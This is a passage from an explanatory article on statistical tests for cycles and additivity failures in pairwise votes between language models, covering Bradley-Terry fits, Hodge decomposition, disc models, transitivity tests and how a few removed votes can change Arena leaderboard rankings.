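The curl depends only on the win rates, but the cyclic share and the scores also depend on how much weight each pair gets. Jiang and colleagues weight each pair by its number of comparisons, which leaves larger leftovers on pairs with few votes. If the A–C pair has ten times as many votes as each of the other two, its leftover is 0.07 and theirs are 0.69 each, which still add up to 1.45.

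### What the share counts besides cycles

A nonzero curl is not yet a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, the results form a cycle only when the curl exceeds the sum of those two log-odds. This follows from the conditions in Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, which state each kind of stochastic transitivity as an upper limit on the curl. With win rates of 70% and 60%, strong stochastic transitivity holds up to a curl of 0.41, and a cycle appears above 1.25:

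| A over C | Curl | Cyclic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0 | 0% | Log-odds add up |
| 72% | 0.31 | 2% | Strong stochastic transitivity holds |
| 55% | 1.05 | 40% | Only a weaker form holds, but there is no cycle |
| 45% | 1.45 | 76% | Cycle |

When A beats C in 55% of votes, the "cyclic" share is 40% even though the models can be ranked consistently as A, B, C. With three models, a share below one third rules out a cycle and a share above two thirds guarantees one. A share between those values can occur with or without a cycle.

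A larger table can contain a cycle even when its cyclic share is tiny. Suppose we add a weak model D to the invented table, and it loses to A, B and C in 95% of votes. The cycle among A, B and C is unchanged, but the cyclic share drops from 76% to 3% because D's heavy defeats make up most of the sum of squares. A leaderboard that includes many old or small models could therefore have a very low cyclic share and still be unreliable at the top. To judge the order of the leading models, one should calculate the share for those models alone.

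Sampling noise has the opposite effect. If 20 models are equally good and every pair has the same number of votes, all departures from 50% are noise, and on average 90% of their squared size falls in the cyclic part. This is because 171 of the table's 190 independent numbers describe cyclic patterns and the other 19 describe differences in score. More votes shrink the noise in both parts by the same factor, so the share stays at 90%.

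When the models do differ, more votes reduce the cyclic share caused by noise, but it can take thousands of votes per pair. If fifteen models were evenly spaced over 34 Elo points, the recent spread of Arena's top fifteen, and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their true cyclic share would be zero. The measured share would still be around 72% with 100 votes per pair, about 29% with 1,000, and about 4% with 10,000, so a cyclic share means little unless the number of votes is also reported.

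### Keeping the cyclic part in the model

Instead of discarding the cyclic part, a rating model can store it. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the paper that also introduced Nash averaging, proposed multidimensional Elo. In its simplest form, each player has a rating *r* and two further numbers, *a* and *b*:

log-odds(*i* over *j*) = *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + (*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ)

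The term in brackets changes sign when *i* and *j* swap places, as log-odds must. It can represent a cycle if the players' points (*a*, *b*) lie around a circle. For the invented table, the points (0.75, 0) for A, (−0.37, 0.65) for B and (−0.37, −0.65) for C make the term about 0.48 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Adding each pair's score difference to this term recovers all three win rates. More complicated tables may need more pairs of numbers.

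Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on published results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. They looked closely at three programs that earlier work had found to form a cycle: an AlphaGo version that used a value network to estimate who was winning, another that used a policy network to suggest moves, and Zen.

| | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
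|---|---|---|---|
| Value network over policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, and multidimensional Elo gave the right winner in all three. Over all eight programs, the typical error in a win rate fell from about 11 percentage points to 5. Some improvement was inevitable, since multidimensional Elo has three numbers per program where Elo has one, and eight programs have only 28 pairs. The example shows that the extra numbers can describe a cycle, but testing prediction requires win rates that were not used in the fit.

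Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, examined tables without cycles in which giving each player a single score still predicts the wrong winner. Suppose X wins 60% of its games against Y and 60% against Z, while Y wins 90% against Z. Because Y has the higher average win rate (65% against 60%), Elo rates Y about 25 points above X and predicts that Y will win 54% of their games. If X's win rate against both opponents is *γ* and Y's against Z is *δ*, this error occurs whenever *δ* is greater than 3*γ* − 1. The cyclic share in the example is 31%, all of which comes from additivity failure.

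Bertrand and colleagues' own model, the disc model, has two numbers per player, *u* and *v*:

log-odds(*i* over *j*) = *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ*u*ⱼ

This is the bracketed term from multidimensional Elo without the separate ratings. If every *v* is positive, the formula can be rearranged:

log-odds(*i* over *j*) = *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ (*u*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ/*v*ⱼ)

The ratio *u*/*v* is then a player's strength, and the stronger player is the favourite. Bertrand and colleagues call *v* consistency. A player with a high *v* more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If every *v* is 1, the disc model reduces to Bradley-Terry. It fits X, Y and Z exactly with strengths of 0, −0.06 and −0.41 and consistencies of 1, 6.4 and 1. Y is slightly weaker than X but far more consistent, which explains its heavy wins over Z.

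Apart from borderline cases, a single disc is fully cyclic if the players' points surround the origin and fully transitive otherwise. Any table is a sum of discs, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of them is transitive. They propose classifying a table by its largest disc, which is a coarser measure than the cyclic share. One disc can reproduce any three-player table, so their method classifies the invented table as wholly cyclic, while the Hodge decomposition attributes 24% of it to differences in score.

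Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the win rates in a range of games and fitted each model to the rest. On average, the disc model predicted the hidden win rates better than multidimensional Elo, with fewer numbers per player. In tables of pure noise, extra numbers per player made predictions worse. In a simulated game that was half additive and half cyclic, a single disc barely improved on Elo, with a mean squared error of 0.034 against 0.036. Using two discs reduced the error to 0.0025.

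They also fitted discs to online chess and to StarCraft II, a strategy game with a reputation for cycles. The chess disc was fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. This is the result to expect if noise had created the apparent cycles, although the filter also changed which players remained. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even with a minimum of 200 games per pair.

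Okahara and colleagues account for noise within the model itself, a Bayesian version of Bradley-Terry that estimates scores and a full cyclic part together. The model pulls each component of the cyclic part towards zero unless the data strongly support it. It can also attribute some of the cyclic part to known features of a pairing. So far, they have applied it to dominance contests between animals.

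### Missing pairs and perfect records

When some pairs of models have not been compared, row averages no longer give the best scores, and the least-squares fit should use only the observed pairs. Filling in the missing results can inflate the cyclic share. If the A–C result were missing from the invented table, one score per model would fit the other two win rates perfectly, and the cyclic share would be zero. Entering 50% for A–C would raise it to 59% without adding any evidence. Strang and colleagues also warn that filling in missing results at random overstates intransitivity.

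Missing matchups can also hide cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each in 99% of games, but A has never played C and B has never played D. No three of these players have all played each other, so the cycle can't be detected from the curl of a triple. Strang and colleagues therefore define the curl for loops of any length. Jiang and colleagues define it only for triples and call the remainder the harmonic part, which is always zero in a complete table.

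The number of independent loops is the number of observed pairs, minus the number of models, plus one. A leaderboard that compares every model only with a fixed baseline has no loops, so its cyclic share is zero whatever the voters prefer. Strang and colleagues also show that when players' traits are drawn at random, competition becomes more cyclic on average as more pairs can meet. Comparing the cyclic shares of two leaderboards with different coverage is therefore misleading. A better statistical model cannot make up for the missing pairs. Okahara and colleagues point out that estimates for unobserved pairs are extrapolation, and that recovering the full structure requires data on every pair.

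Win rates of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. Replacing them with a nearby value makes the calculation possible, but the result depends on the value chosen. In the Go example, the policy-network version won every game against Zen. Treating that record as a 95% win rate gives the three programs a cyclic share of 61%, while 99% gives 52% and 99.9% gives 46%.

Bertrand and colleagues avoid the substitution by fitting predicted probabilities directly to the observed win rates with cross-entropy, the same measure of error that maximum likelihood uses. The update rule for multidimensional Elo, like the original Elo rule, also works with single wins and losses. Jiang and colleagues list another option, replacing log-odds with the win rate minus the loss rate. This difference is always finite, and using it gives the invented table a cyclic share of 78%, close to the original 76%. However, even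 a table that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly will then show a small cyclic part.

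## Telling a real cycle from noise

### How often noise alone makes a cycle

Win rates are estimated from a limited number of votes, so a table can contain a cycle that more votes would remove. If three models are equally good, each pairing is a coin toss, and the table shows a cycle a quarter of the time. The same is true if the judge always picks the first answer and the order is random. More votes don't make these cycles less likely, because the win rates get closer to 50% but can still fall on either side of it.

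Extra votes do help when the models differ. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each model beats those below it in 55% of votes. Let *q* be the chance that the sample shows the wrong winner for a pair. A cycle appears if only the A–C result is wrong, with probability *q*(1 − *q*)², or if only the other two are wrong, with probability *q*²(1 − *q*). Together these come to *q*(1 − *q*):

| Votes per pair | Wrong winner in a given pair | Apparent cycle |
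|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 13% |
| 300 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

A longer leaderboard has many more triples that could look cyclic by chance. Fifty models form 19,600 triples. If all the models were equal, about 4,900 triples would look cyclic. If each model beat every lower-ranked one in 55% of votes, about 14 would still look cyclic with 1,000 votes per pair. Models at the top of a real leaderboard are closer together than that. Arena's top fifteen recently spanned 34 Elo points. If they were evenly spaced, on average more than 90 of their 455 triples would look cyclic with 100 votes per pair, and about 33 with 1,000, even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right.

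The number of cycles in a table means little without an estimate of how many noise alone would produce. Simulation can provide one by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, then repeatedly drawing new votes from its predicted win rates, with the same number of votes per pair, and counting the cycles each time. The estimate tends to be slightly low because noise spreads the fitted scores further apart than the true ones.

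### Evidence that a cycle exists

A cycle among three models is real only if all three pairwise preferences are real, so each pair has to pass its own test. In a one-sided 5% test, a pair passes if evenly matched models would produce a result at least that lopsided less than 5% of the time. The three tests don't require a correction for multiple comparisons, because a false alarm occurs only if all three pairs pass. If the cycle isn't real, at least one pair has no more than a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all three pass is also at most 5%.

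In the invented table, A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 55%. If the sample shows exactly these rates, the A–B pair passes the test with about 17 votes, B–C with about 68 and C–A with about 270. The number of votes needed therefore depends on the closest pair. If C's true win rate against A is 55%, the sample rate will be lower than that about half the time, so the C–A pair needs about 620 votes to have an 80% chance of passing.

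This works only for a triple chosen before anyone has looked at the results. Someone who searches 50 models for a cycle and then tests one they find has in effect tested all 1,225 pairs. Dividing the 5% error rate among the pairs raises the requirement for a 55% win rate from 270 votes to about 1,700. Correcting for the number of pairs is enough, even though there are many more triples, because a triple can show a false cycle only if at least one of its pairs has the wrong winner.

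*On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) divides error the same way in a test that runs while votes arrive. The basic version collects votes on each pair until the winner is clear, then checks whether the results form a cycle. The improved version reports a cycle as soon as the settled pairs contain one, and transitivity as soon as the unsettled pairs can no longer create one. With three models, for example, if B has clearly beaten both A and C, the A–C result can't create a cycle.

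In the simulations, every true win rate was more than five percentage points from 50%. When the preferences were transitive, the basic version took an average of 5,540 votes for four models and 52,214 for eight, or roughly 920 and 1,860 per pair. The improved version was always faster, especially with many models and a cycle in the preferences, because it could stop once it found a cycle. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the win rate's distance from 50%, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

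Haddenhorst and colleagues tested only for cycles because they proved that, for stronger conditions such as strong stochastic transitivity, no test with guaranteed error rates has a bounded expected running time. Testing for strong stochastic transitivity requires comparing A's win rate over C with another win rate instead of with 50%. Telling whether those two rates are equal or slightly different can take arbitrarily many votes, because the difference can be arbitrarily small.

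### Evidence that no cycle exists

Tests can miss a real cycle when there are too few votes, so failing to find one does not show that preferences are transitive. With 100 votes per pair, the three tests described above would miss even the strong cycle in the invented table about 85% of the time.

To support transitivity, a test has to start from the opposite assumption, that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and see whether the votes rule this out. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, does this by comparing how well the votes fit with and without a violation:

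1. Take three models and list their win rates around the loop: A over B, B over C, C over A. Transitivity fails if all three are at least 50% or all three are at most 50%, unless all are exactly 50%.
2. For each win rate *r*, based on *n* votes, calculate *D* = 2*n*[*r* ln(2*r*) + (1 − *r*) ln(2(1 − *r*))]. This is zero for an even match and grows with both the margin and the number of votes.
3. Add up *D* for the win rates below 50%, and separately for those above 50%. The smaller sum measures the evidence against the nearest violation.
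4. Do the same for every triple and take the smallest result, *T*.
5. If *T* is above 4.23, conclude at the 5% level that preferences are transitive.

Suppose models A, B and C are ranked in that order, and each beats those below it in 55% of votes. The win rates around the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) are then 55%, 55% and 45%. The one below 50% contributes about 0.010*n* and the two above it together contribute about 0.020*n*. *T* is the smaller sum, 0.010*n*, which passes 4.23 at about 420 votes per pair. If A instead beat C in 60% of votes, about 210 would be enough, because that result would contribute more than the other two together and *T* would be their 0.020*n*. In the invented table, all three win rates around the loop are above 50%, so nothing contributes to the sum for those below and *T* is zero however many votes there are.

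The cutoff is based on the case where a violation is easiest to miss, in which A and B are evenly matched, as are B and C, but C always beats A. Chance can then make B appear to beat A, or C appear to beat B, and either result alone makes the three pairings fit a consistent order. A test of one pair would need a cutoff of only 2.71, but this test needs 4.23 because chance results in either of two pairs can hide the violation.

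Toyoda proves that the same cutoff works for any number of models, because adding triples can only lower *T*. A single close triple can therefore prevent a positive result. Arena's leader is expected to beat the runner-up in 51% of votes. If the higher-ranked model won every pair in a triple at that rate, a positive result would require about 10,600 votes per pair, compared with Arena's average of about 100.

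In simulations with up to 15 models, Toyoda's test wrongly declared transitivity about 5% of the time in the worst case, as intended. The test by Haddenhorst and colleagues made this error much more often, and its error rate rose with more votes. Its guarantee didn't apply because it requires every win rate to be a minimum distance from 50% (4 percentage points in these simulations), and two of the pairs were exactly even. When all win rates were 55%, just beyond that minimum, their test generally detected transitivity more often than Toyoda's. At 65%, Toyoda's test needed fewer votes.

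Toyoda's theory requires independent votes and the same number of them for every pair, which no public voting site provides. An analyst could discard votes at random until the numbers match, but every pair would then keep only as many votes as the least-compared pair has. Many sets of models will have too few votes to show whether a cycle exists.

### Testing whether one score per model fits

Win rates can be inconsistent with a single score per model even when they don't form a cycle, and a test for this broader inconsistency can combine small discrepancies from every pair. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) square the gap between each pair's average result and the difference in fitted scores, multiply it by the pair's number of comparisons, and sum over all pairs. Jiang and colleagues had proposed this sum as a certificate of reliability, without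 saying how large a value should cause concern. Singh and Davidov derive the sum's distribution when one score per model is correct, which provides a cutoff. Their main results are for graded outcomes such as points margins, and they discuss an extension to wins and losses.

The older Kendall–Smith test, from 1940, counts cyclic triples and ignores the size of each win, so a 51% win rate counts the same as a 90% win rate. Singh and Davidov compared it with two other tests on 30 simulated competitors with 10 comparisons per pair, where two overlapping triples broke the adding-up rule. The Kendall–Smith test detected the violation in 7.8% of runs, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. A version that used the margins around each triple detected it in 49.6% of runs, and the test based on all the squared gaps detected it in 81.8%.

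Uneven data can make this test miss a failure too. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest averaged 2.5. Using every pair, the test found a discrepancy in one triple in only 10.7% of runs. Using only the pairs with at least 10 comparisons raised that to 67.8%, because the thinly sampled pairs had mostly added noise. If the number of comparisons per pair stays fixed while the number of competitors grows, the full test eventually can't detect a few inconsistent triples. Limiting the test to a small suspect group chosen in advance can make them detectable again.

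Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine National Basketball Association seasons and rejected the model that gives each team a single score in all nine, with a *p*-value below 0.001 in eight. They also used head-to-head records to identify 12 teams in the 2023–24 season as "cyclical". This list is much weaker evidence, because teams meet only a few times a season and evenly split records counted towards cycles.

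A held-out check tests whether a model with cyclic terms predicts new votes better than Bradley-Terry. The analyst fits both models to most of the votes and compares their predictions for the rest. The usual measure is log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. The cyclic terms improve these predictions only if the patterns they fitted recur in the held-out votes.

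With *N* training votes, each extra parameter raises the expected log loss on a new vote by about 1/(2*N*). For the invented table, Bradley-Terry's loss is 0.028 per vote higher than that of the true win rates, so adding one cyclic term improves predictions within a few dozen votes. For 50 models, a full cyclic part adds 1,176 parameters. With 100,000 training votes, these add 0.006 to the expected loss per vote, so they help only if Bradley-Terry's predictions are typically off by more than about five percentage points. Two extra parameters per model, as in multidimensional Elo, would help if the predictions were typically off by more than about 1.6 points, provided that they can capture the pattern.

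It is also safer to hold out whole users when splitting the votes into training and test sets. If the same person's votes appear in both, a statistical model can predict better by learning that person's tastes. Better predictions also don't prove that a cycle exists. Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of one model beat each other by more than their scores imply, and extra terms could improve predictions by capturing that alone.

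### What a robust interval estimates

The usual margins of error for scores from a Bradley-Terry model assume that the model is correct, but Arena's method does not. LMSYS defined the true scores as those that would minimise the expected log loss given unlimited votes, with every pair of models weighted equally by default. These best-fitting scores exist even if no set of scores reproduces the win rates.

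LMSYS used "sandwich" standard errors to estimate the uncertainty in its scores. The ordinary formula calculates this uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood, or how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move. It assumes that votes vary around the predictions as much as the model implies. The sandwich formula estimates that variation from the votes and places it between two copies of the inverse curvature. If the model is correct, the two formulas agree in large samples. LMSYS also tried the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the votes, but chose sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples.

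Even with many votes, a valid confidence interval can mislead. In the invented table, the best-fitting scores put C 12 Elo points above B, although B beats C in 60% of their votes. With somewhat over 2,000 votes per pair, a 95% interval for that gap would exclude zero, and the leaderboard could report with confidence that C ranks above B. The interval is correct for the gap between the best-fitting scores, but it doesn't show which model wins when voters compare B and C directly.

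The interval also depends on how the pairs are weighted. B overtakes C when A–C votes count for much less than the others, and a robust interval around B's lead would be equally valid. The sandwich formula, as normally applied, also treats many similar votes from one person as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

### Top ranks that depend on a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effect and refitted the scores exactly. Any change they report is therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets of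 votes that would also change the leader.

In a set of 57,477 human votes from Arena, removing two votes made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. Removing three changed the top five. In both of the decisive votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets affect scores more because a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability of winning. Losing a match that a model should win 90% of the time pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as losing an even match.

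Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the exercise with a similar method. The table shows how many removed votes were enough to change the leader:

| Source of votes | Number of votes | Huang and colleagues | Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 |
| Arena, machine judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 |
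| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Both methods search only approximately for the most damaging set, so each figure is an upper limit and the lower one is more informative. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up best because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. But they also found that stability depended on the gaps between scores, and MT-Bench compares only six models, so its leader may simply have been further ahead.

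Removing a few votes can change a ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, so no cycle is possible, and one leads by 501 votes to 499. Removing three of the leader's wins puts the other model ahead. If the models were exactly equal, a lead of two votes or fewer would occur about 8% of the time. A longer leaderboard has many neighbouring pairs, and some will be almost level by chance even if the Bradley-Terry model describes every vote correctly.

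The two most influential votes are also very different from two typical votes. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100. Confidence intervals describe this kind of random variation, whereas removing the most influential votes shows whether a conclusion depends on a few unusual votes.

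Reporting ranks with intervals makes them more stable, but in two studies, removing fewer than 30 votes still changed the rankings. When Huang and colleagues let models with overlapping intervals share a rank, they had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change which Arena models ranked first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed two votes to swap the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, and 19 to move the lower model's whole interval above the other's.

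Removing a whole model comes closer to testing for non-transitivity. If one score per model described voters' preferences exactly and votes were plentiful, the remaining models would keep their order. In the invented table, C ranks above B when all three models are present, but B ranks above C once A is removed. On the human-voted Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the model with the most influence on the ranking, along with its 6.2% of the votes. This changed the rank of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by 10 places. On MT-Bench, removing the most influential model took away 30.3% of the votes but left the order of the other five unchanged.

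Noise could account for some or all of the movement on Arena, because the removed votes had also helped to rank the other models. One could estimate how much by simulating votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, keeping the real number of votes for each pair, and then removing the same model. If the simulated rankings changed as much as the real one, the movement would not be evidence against giving each model a single score.

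## How cyclic the votes between language models are

Researchers have run several of these tests on real votes and found clear evidence that win rates between related models break the adding-up rule. The evidence for cycles is much weaker. Some tables contain cycles, but mostly among models so closely matched that noise could be the cause.

### Related models

The most thorough test of additivity comes from Bakshi and colleagues. They classified pairs of models as related or unrelated before looking at any votes, then allowed results between related models to be more or less lopsided than the scores imply:

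log-odds(*i* over *j*) = *k*(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

The multiplier *k* is 1 for unrelated pairs and has separate values for versions of the same model, different sizes within a generation, and other models from the same lab. The main dataset, the 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023–24, covered 129 models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 50 non-tied votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs, or about 430 per pair. A second dataset contained 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, cast from April to July 2025.

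| Votes used | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, main result | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) |
| Only pairs with at least 200 votes | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| A separate score for each model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Ties counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
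| 2025 | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. The result between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B is somewhat stronger than the average for comparisons between model sizes.

These are additivity failures, not cycles. Because *k* is positive, the multipliers change the odds, but the model with the higher score still wins every pairing.

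Bakshi and colleagues got the same result from a simpler check, which compared each pair's head-to-head log-odds with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. For unrelated pairs, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the implied ones, almost exactly the ratio of 1 that additivity requires. The ratio was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for models from the same lab.

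The effect is also unlikely to come from launches, when Arena collects many votes on a new model. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The treatment of ties matters more, because counting a tie as half a win pulls win rates towards 50% and hides roughly half of the effect. Votes between versions of one model ended in a tie 44% of the time, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs.

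The 2025 results are in the same direction, but there are too few votes to estimate the size of each multiplier precisely. With a lower cutoff of 30 votes per pair, the three multipliers together differed from 1 by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.004).

### Why near-copies give lopsided results

Correlated noise would produce this pattern. Suppose the appeal of an answer is the model's score plus a random part that varies with the prompt and the voter. Only the difference in appeal matters in a vote, so whatever randomness two models share cancels out. If the random parts have correlation ρ for a related pair and ρ₀ for an unrelated one, the multiplier is

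*k* = √[(1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)]

A multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 between versions if unrelated models are uncorrelated, or 0.63 if unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3.

The text of the answers partly supports this explanation. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted lopsided results so well that knowing which models were related added little. In the 2024 votes that came with answers, formatting was the better predictor, and knowing which models were related still helped. But the pattern could also come from differences between voters, if related models share features that some voters like and others dislike. Bakshi and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations using Arena's votes.

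In one experiment, four machine judges chose the best of three answers. If each answer had one fixed score, the third answer would not affect the odds between the other two. Replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of the first raised the log-odds of the second over the first by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The near-copy took votes mostly from the first answer. Within single prompts, the shift was only 0.03 and the interval included zero, so part of the effect seems to arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

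### What the correction changes

Adding the multipliers to the 2023–24 leaderboard moved the average model by 2.2 Elo points and left every related pair in the same order. In the 2025 data, a correction based on how similar the answers were moved some models by up to 21 points, mainly those whose answers were unlike the other models' answers. Shifts that large would matter at the top of the current leaderboard, where the models' scores are close together.

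The simplest remedy for a developer comparing a new version with an old one is to collect votes between the two. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. When the new model's votes were spread over unrelated opponents, the estimate stayed biased by about 2.5 points no matter how many votes were collected.

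It is less clear whether multipliers learned from old models can correct the odds for new ones. Bakshi and colleagues fitted scores to the 2025 votes between unrelated models, then used multipliers from the 2023–24 votes to predict the 2025 votes between related ones. The multipliers reduced the log loss of the predicted odds of winning by 0.14 millinats (thousandths of a nat) per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68. The test could hardly have shown a benefit, since even multipliers fitted to the 2025 votes themselves reduced the loss by only 0.40 millinats.

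### How much room is left for cycles

Related models account for only a small part of the gap between votes and scores. In the 2023–24 data, the squared differences between actual and predicted results were 1.71 times as large as sampling error alone would produce. In the 2025 data, with roughly 90 votes per pair, the ratio was 1.13. Both ratios imply that a pair's true win rate typically differs from the prediction by about two percentage points. The three multipliers explain about a tenth of the excess over sampling error in the larger dataset.

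Some of the rest could come from cycles, from changes in the models or voters over more than a year, or from many votes by the same person.

To look for such patterns, Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model with four numbers per competitor, which can represent cycles in the same way as multidimensional Elo. They also tried two flexible models that can stretch the odds but cannot produce cycles. Bradley-Terry's loss was about 1,050 millinats per held-out vote, and none of the three models lowered it by more than 0.2. All three did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs left out of the fit entirely. If stable traits of the language models had produced strong cycles, the four-number model should have been able to predict the votes on those pairs from the votes on other pairs.

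The test is much less sensitive to weak cycles. Near an even match, a two-point error in a win rate increases the log loss by only about 0.8 millinats per vote, compared with 28 for using one score per model in the invented table. Cycles as strong as those in the table can't be common in Arena's votes, but cycles made of 51% and 52% win rates could be.

### Why Elo predicts well when its model is wrong

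Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, reached a similar result with 1,493,621 votes on 129 Arena models. They also examined seven games: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone and the board game Renju. For each dataset, they used half of the results to build extra predictors and tested whether these improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the other half. They rejected the Bradley-Terry model in all eight datasets.

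The rejection of Bradley-Terry was least straightforward for Arena. Tests with the predictors used for most of the games did not reject it. Tests with predictors based on the disc model did (*p* = 0.001), but a disc can represent either a cycle or an additivity failure, so this isn't evidence of cycles in particular. A further test used each model's running Elo rating and rejected Bradley-Terry far more strongly, but changes in the models or voters over time could also lead to rejection.

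Tang and colleagues then had several rating systems predict each result from the earlier ones. The table shows the average log loss, where guessing 50% every time would give 0.693:

| | Average games per player | Elo | Four discs | Each pair's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
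| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Splitting a rating system's total loss into two parts explains why Elo does well with sparse data. The first part is the loss that the best fixed parameters, chosen with hindsight, would have had. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from learning those parameters as the games arrive. A more flexible system reduces the first part but usually increases the second because it has more parameters to learn.

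Elo keeps regret low because each update is a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the last game. The loss is a convex function of the scores, so the steps cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, a standard theorem limits the average regret to a constant times √(*N*/*T*), where *N* is the number of players and *T* the number of games. This guarantee holds however the results are generated, even if they are cyclic. Over many games, Elo will therefore predict nearly as well as the best fixed set of scores, though even those scores may predict poorly. The guarantee does not cover the disc model, whose loss is not convex.

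For the chess data, with 185,000 players and 11.6 million games, √(*N*/*T*) is 0.13. For Arena it is 0.009, so there were plenty of votes to learn a more complicated model. The extra numbers helped in Hearthstone, where the players in the data are types of card deck, with far fewer games. They didn't help on Arena, where even with hindsight the best discs were barely better than the best single scores. Arena's results therefore seem to contain little stable structure that single scores don't capture.

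A rating system can predict games well and still rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players in a clear order of strength, in which the second would beat the third in 60% of games, but the two never play each other. The third plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time, while the second plays half its games against the strongest and loses 99% of those. Elo then rates the third player far above the second, even with unlimited games.

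### Cycles that studies have counted

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) counted 393 cyclic triples in an Arena dataset with 57 models and 244,978 votes, or 1.3% of the 29,260 possible triples. They also found 19 cyclic triples out of a possible 165 in SLAM, a smaller dataset with 11 models and 2,858 votes.

The average pair had about 150 votes on Arena and 52 in SLAM. With 52 votes, the margin of error on an even match is about 14 percentage points either way. Noise could also account for most of the Arena cycles. If the 57 scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, and each pair had 150 votes, votes generated exactly by the Bradley-Terry model would still produce around 300 cycles. A wider spread of scores would produce fewer cycles, but an uneven distribution of votes would produce more, and the real distribution was very uneven.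 Daynauth and colleagues tested their counts only against judges who choose at random. Both datasets passed easily, but this shows only that voters did better than chance.

They also took triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and checked whether the final ranking put them in that order. The Bradley-Terry ranking did for 77% of the Arena triples and 57% of the SLAM triples. Cycles are too rare to account for many of the Arena failures. A triple also fails if the head-to-head result for just one close pair contradicts the scores. Under the same bell-curve assumption, noise alone would reverse about 6% of pairs, which would affect roughly a sixth of all triples.

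Daynauth and colleagues compared rating methods on held-out votes. Each method ranks the models in a single order, so the comparison can't show whether allowing for cycles would improve predictions.

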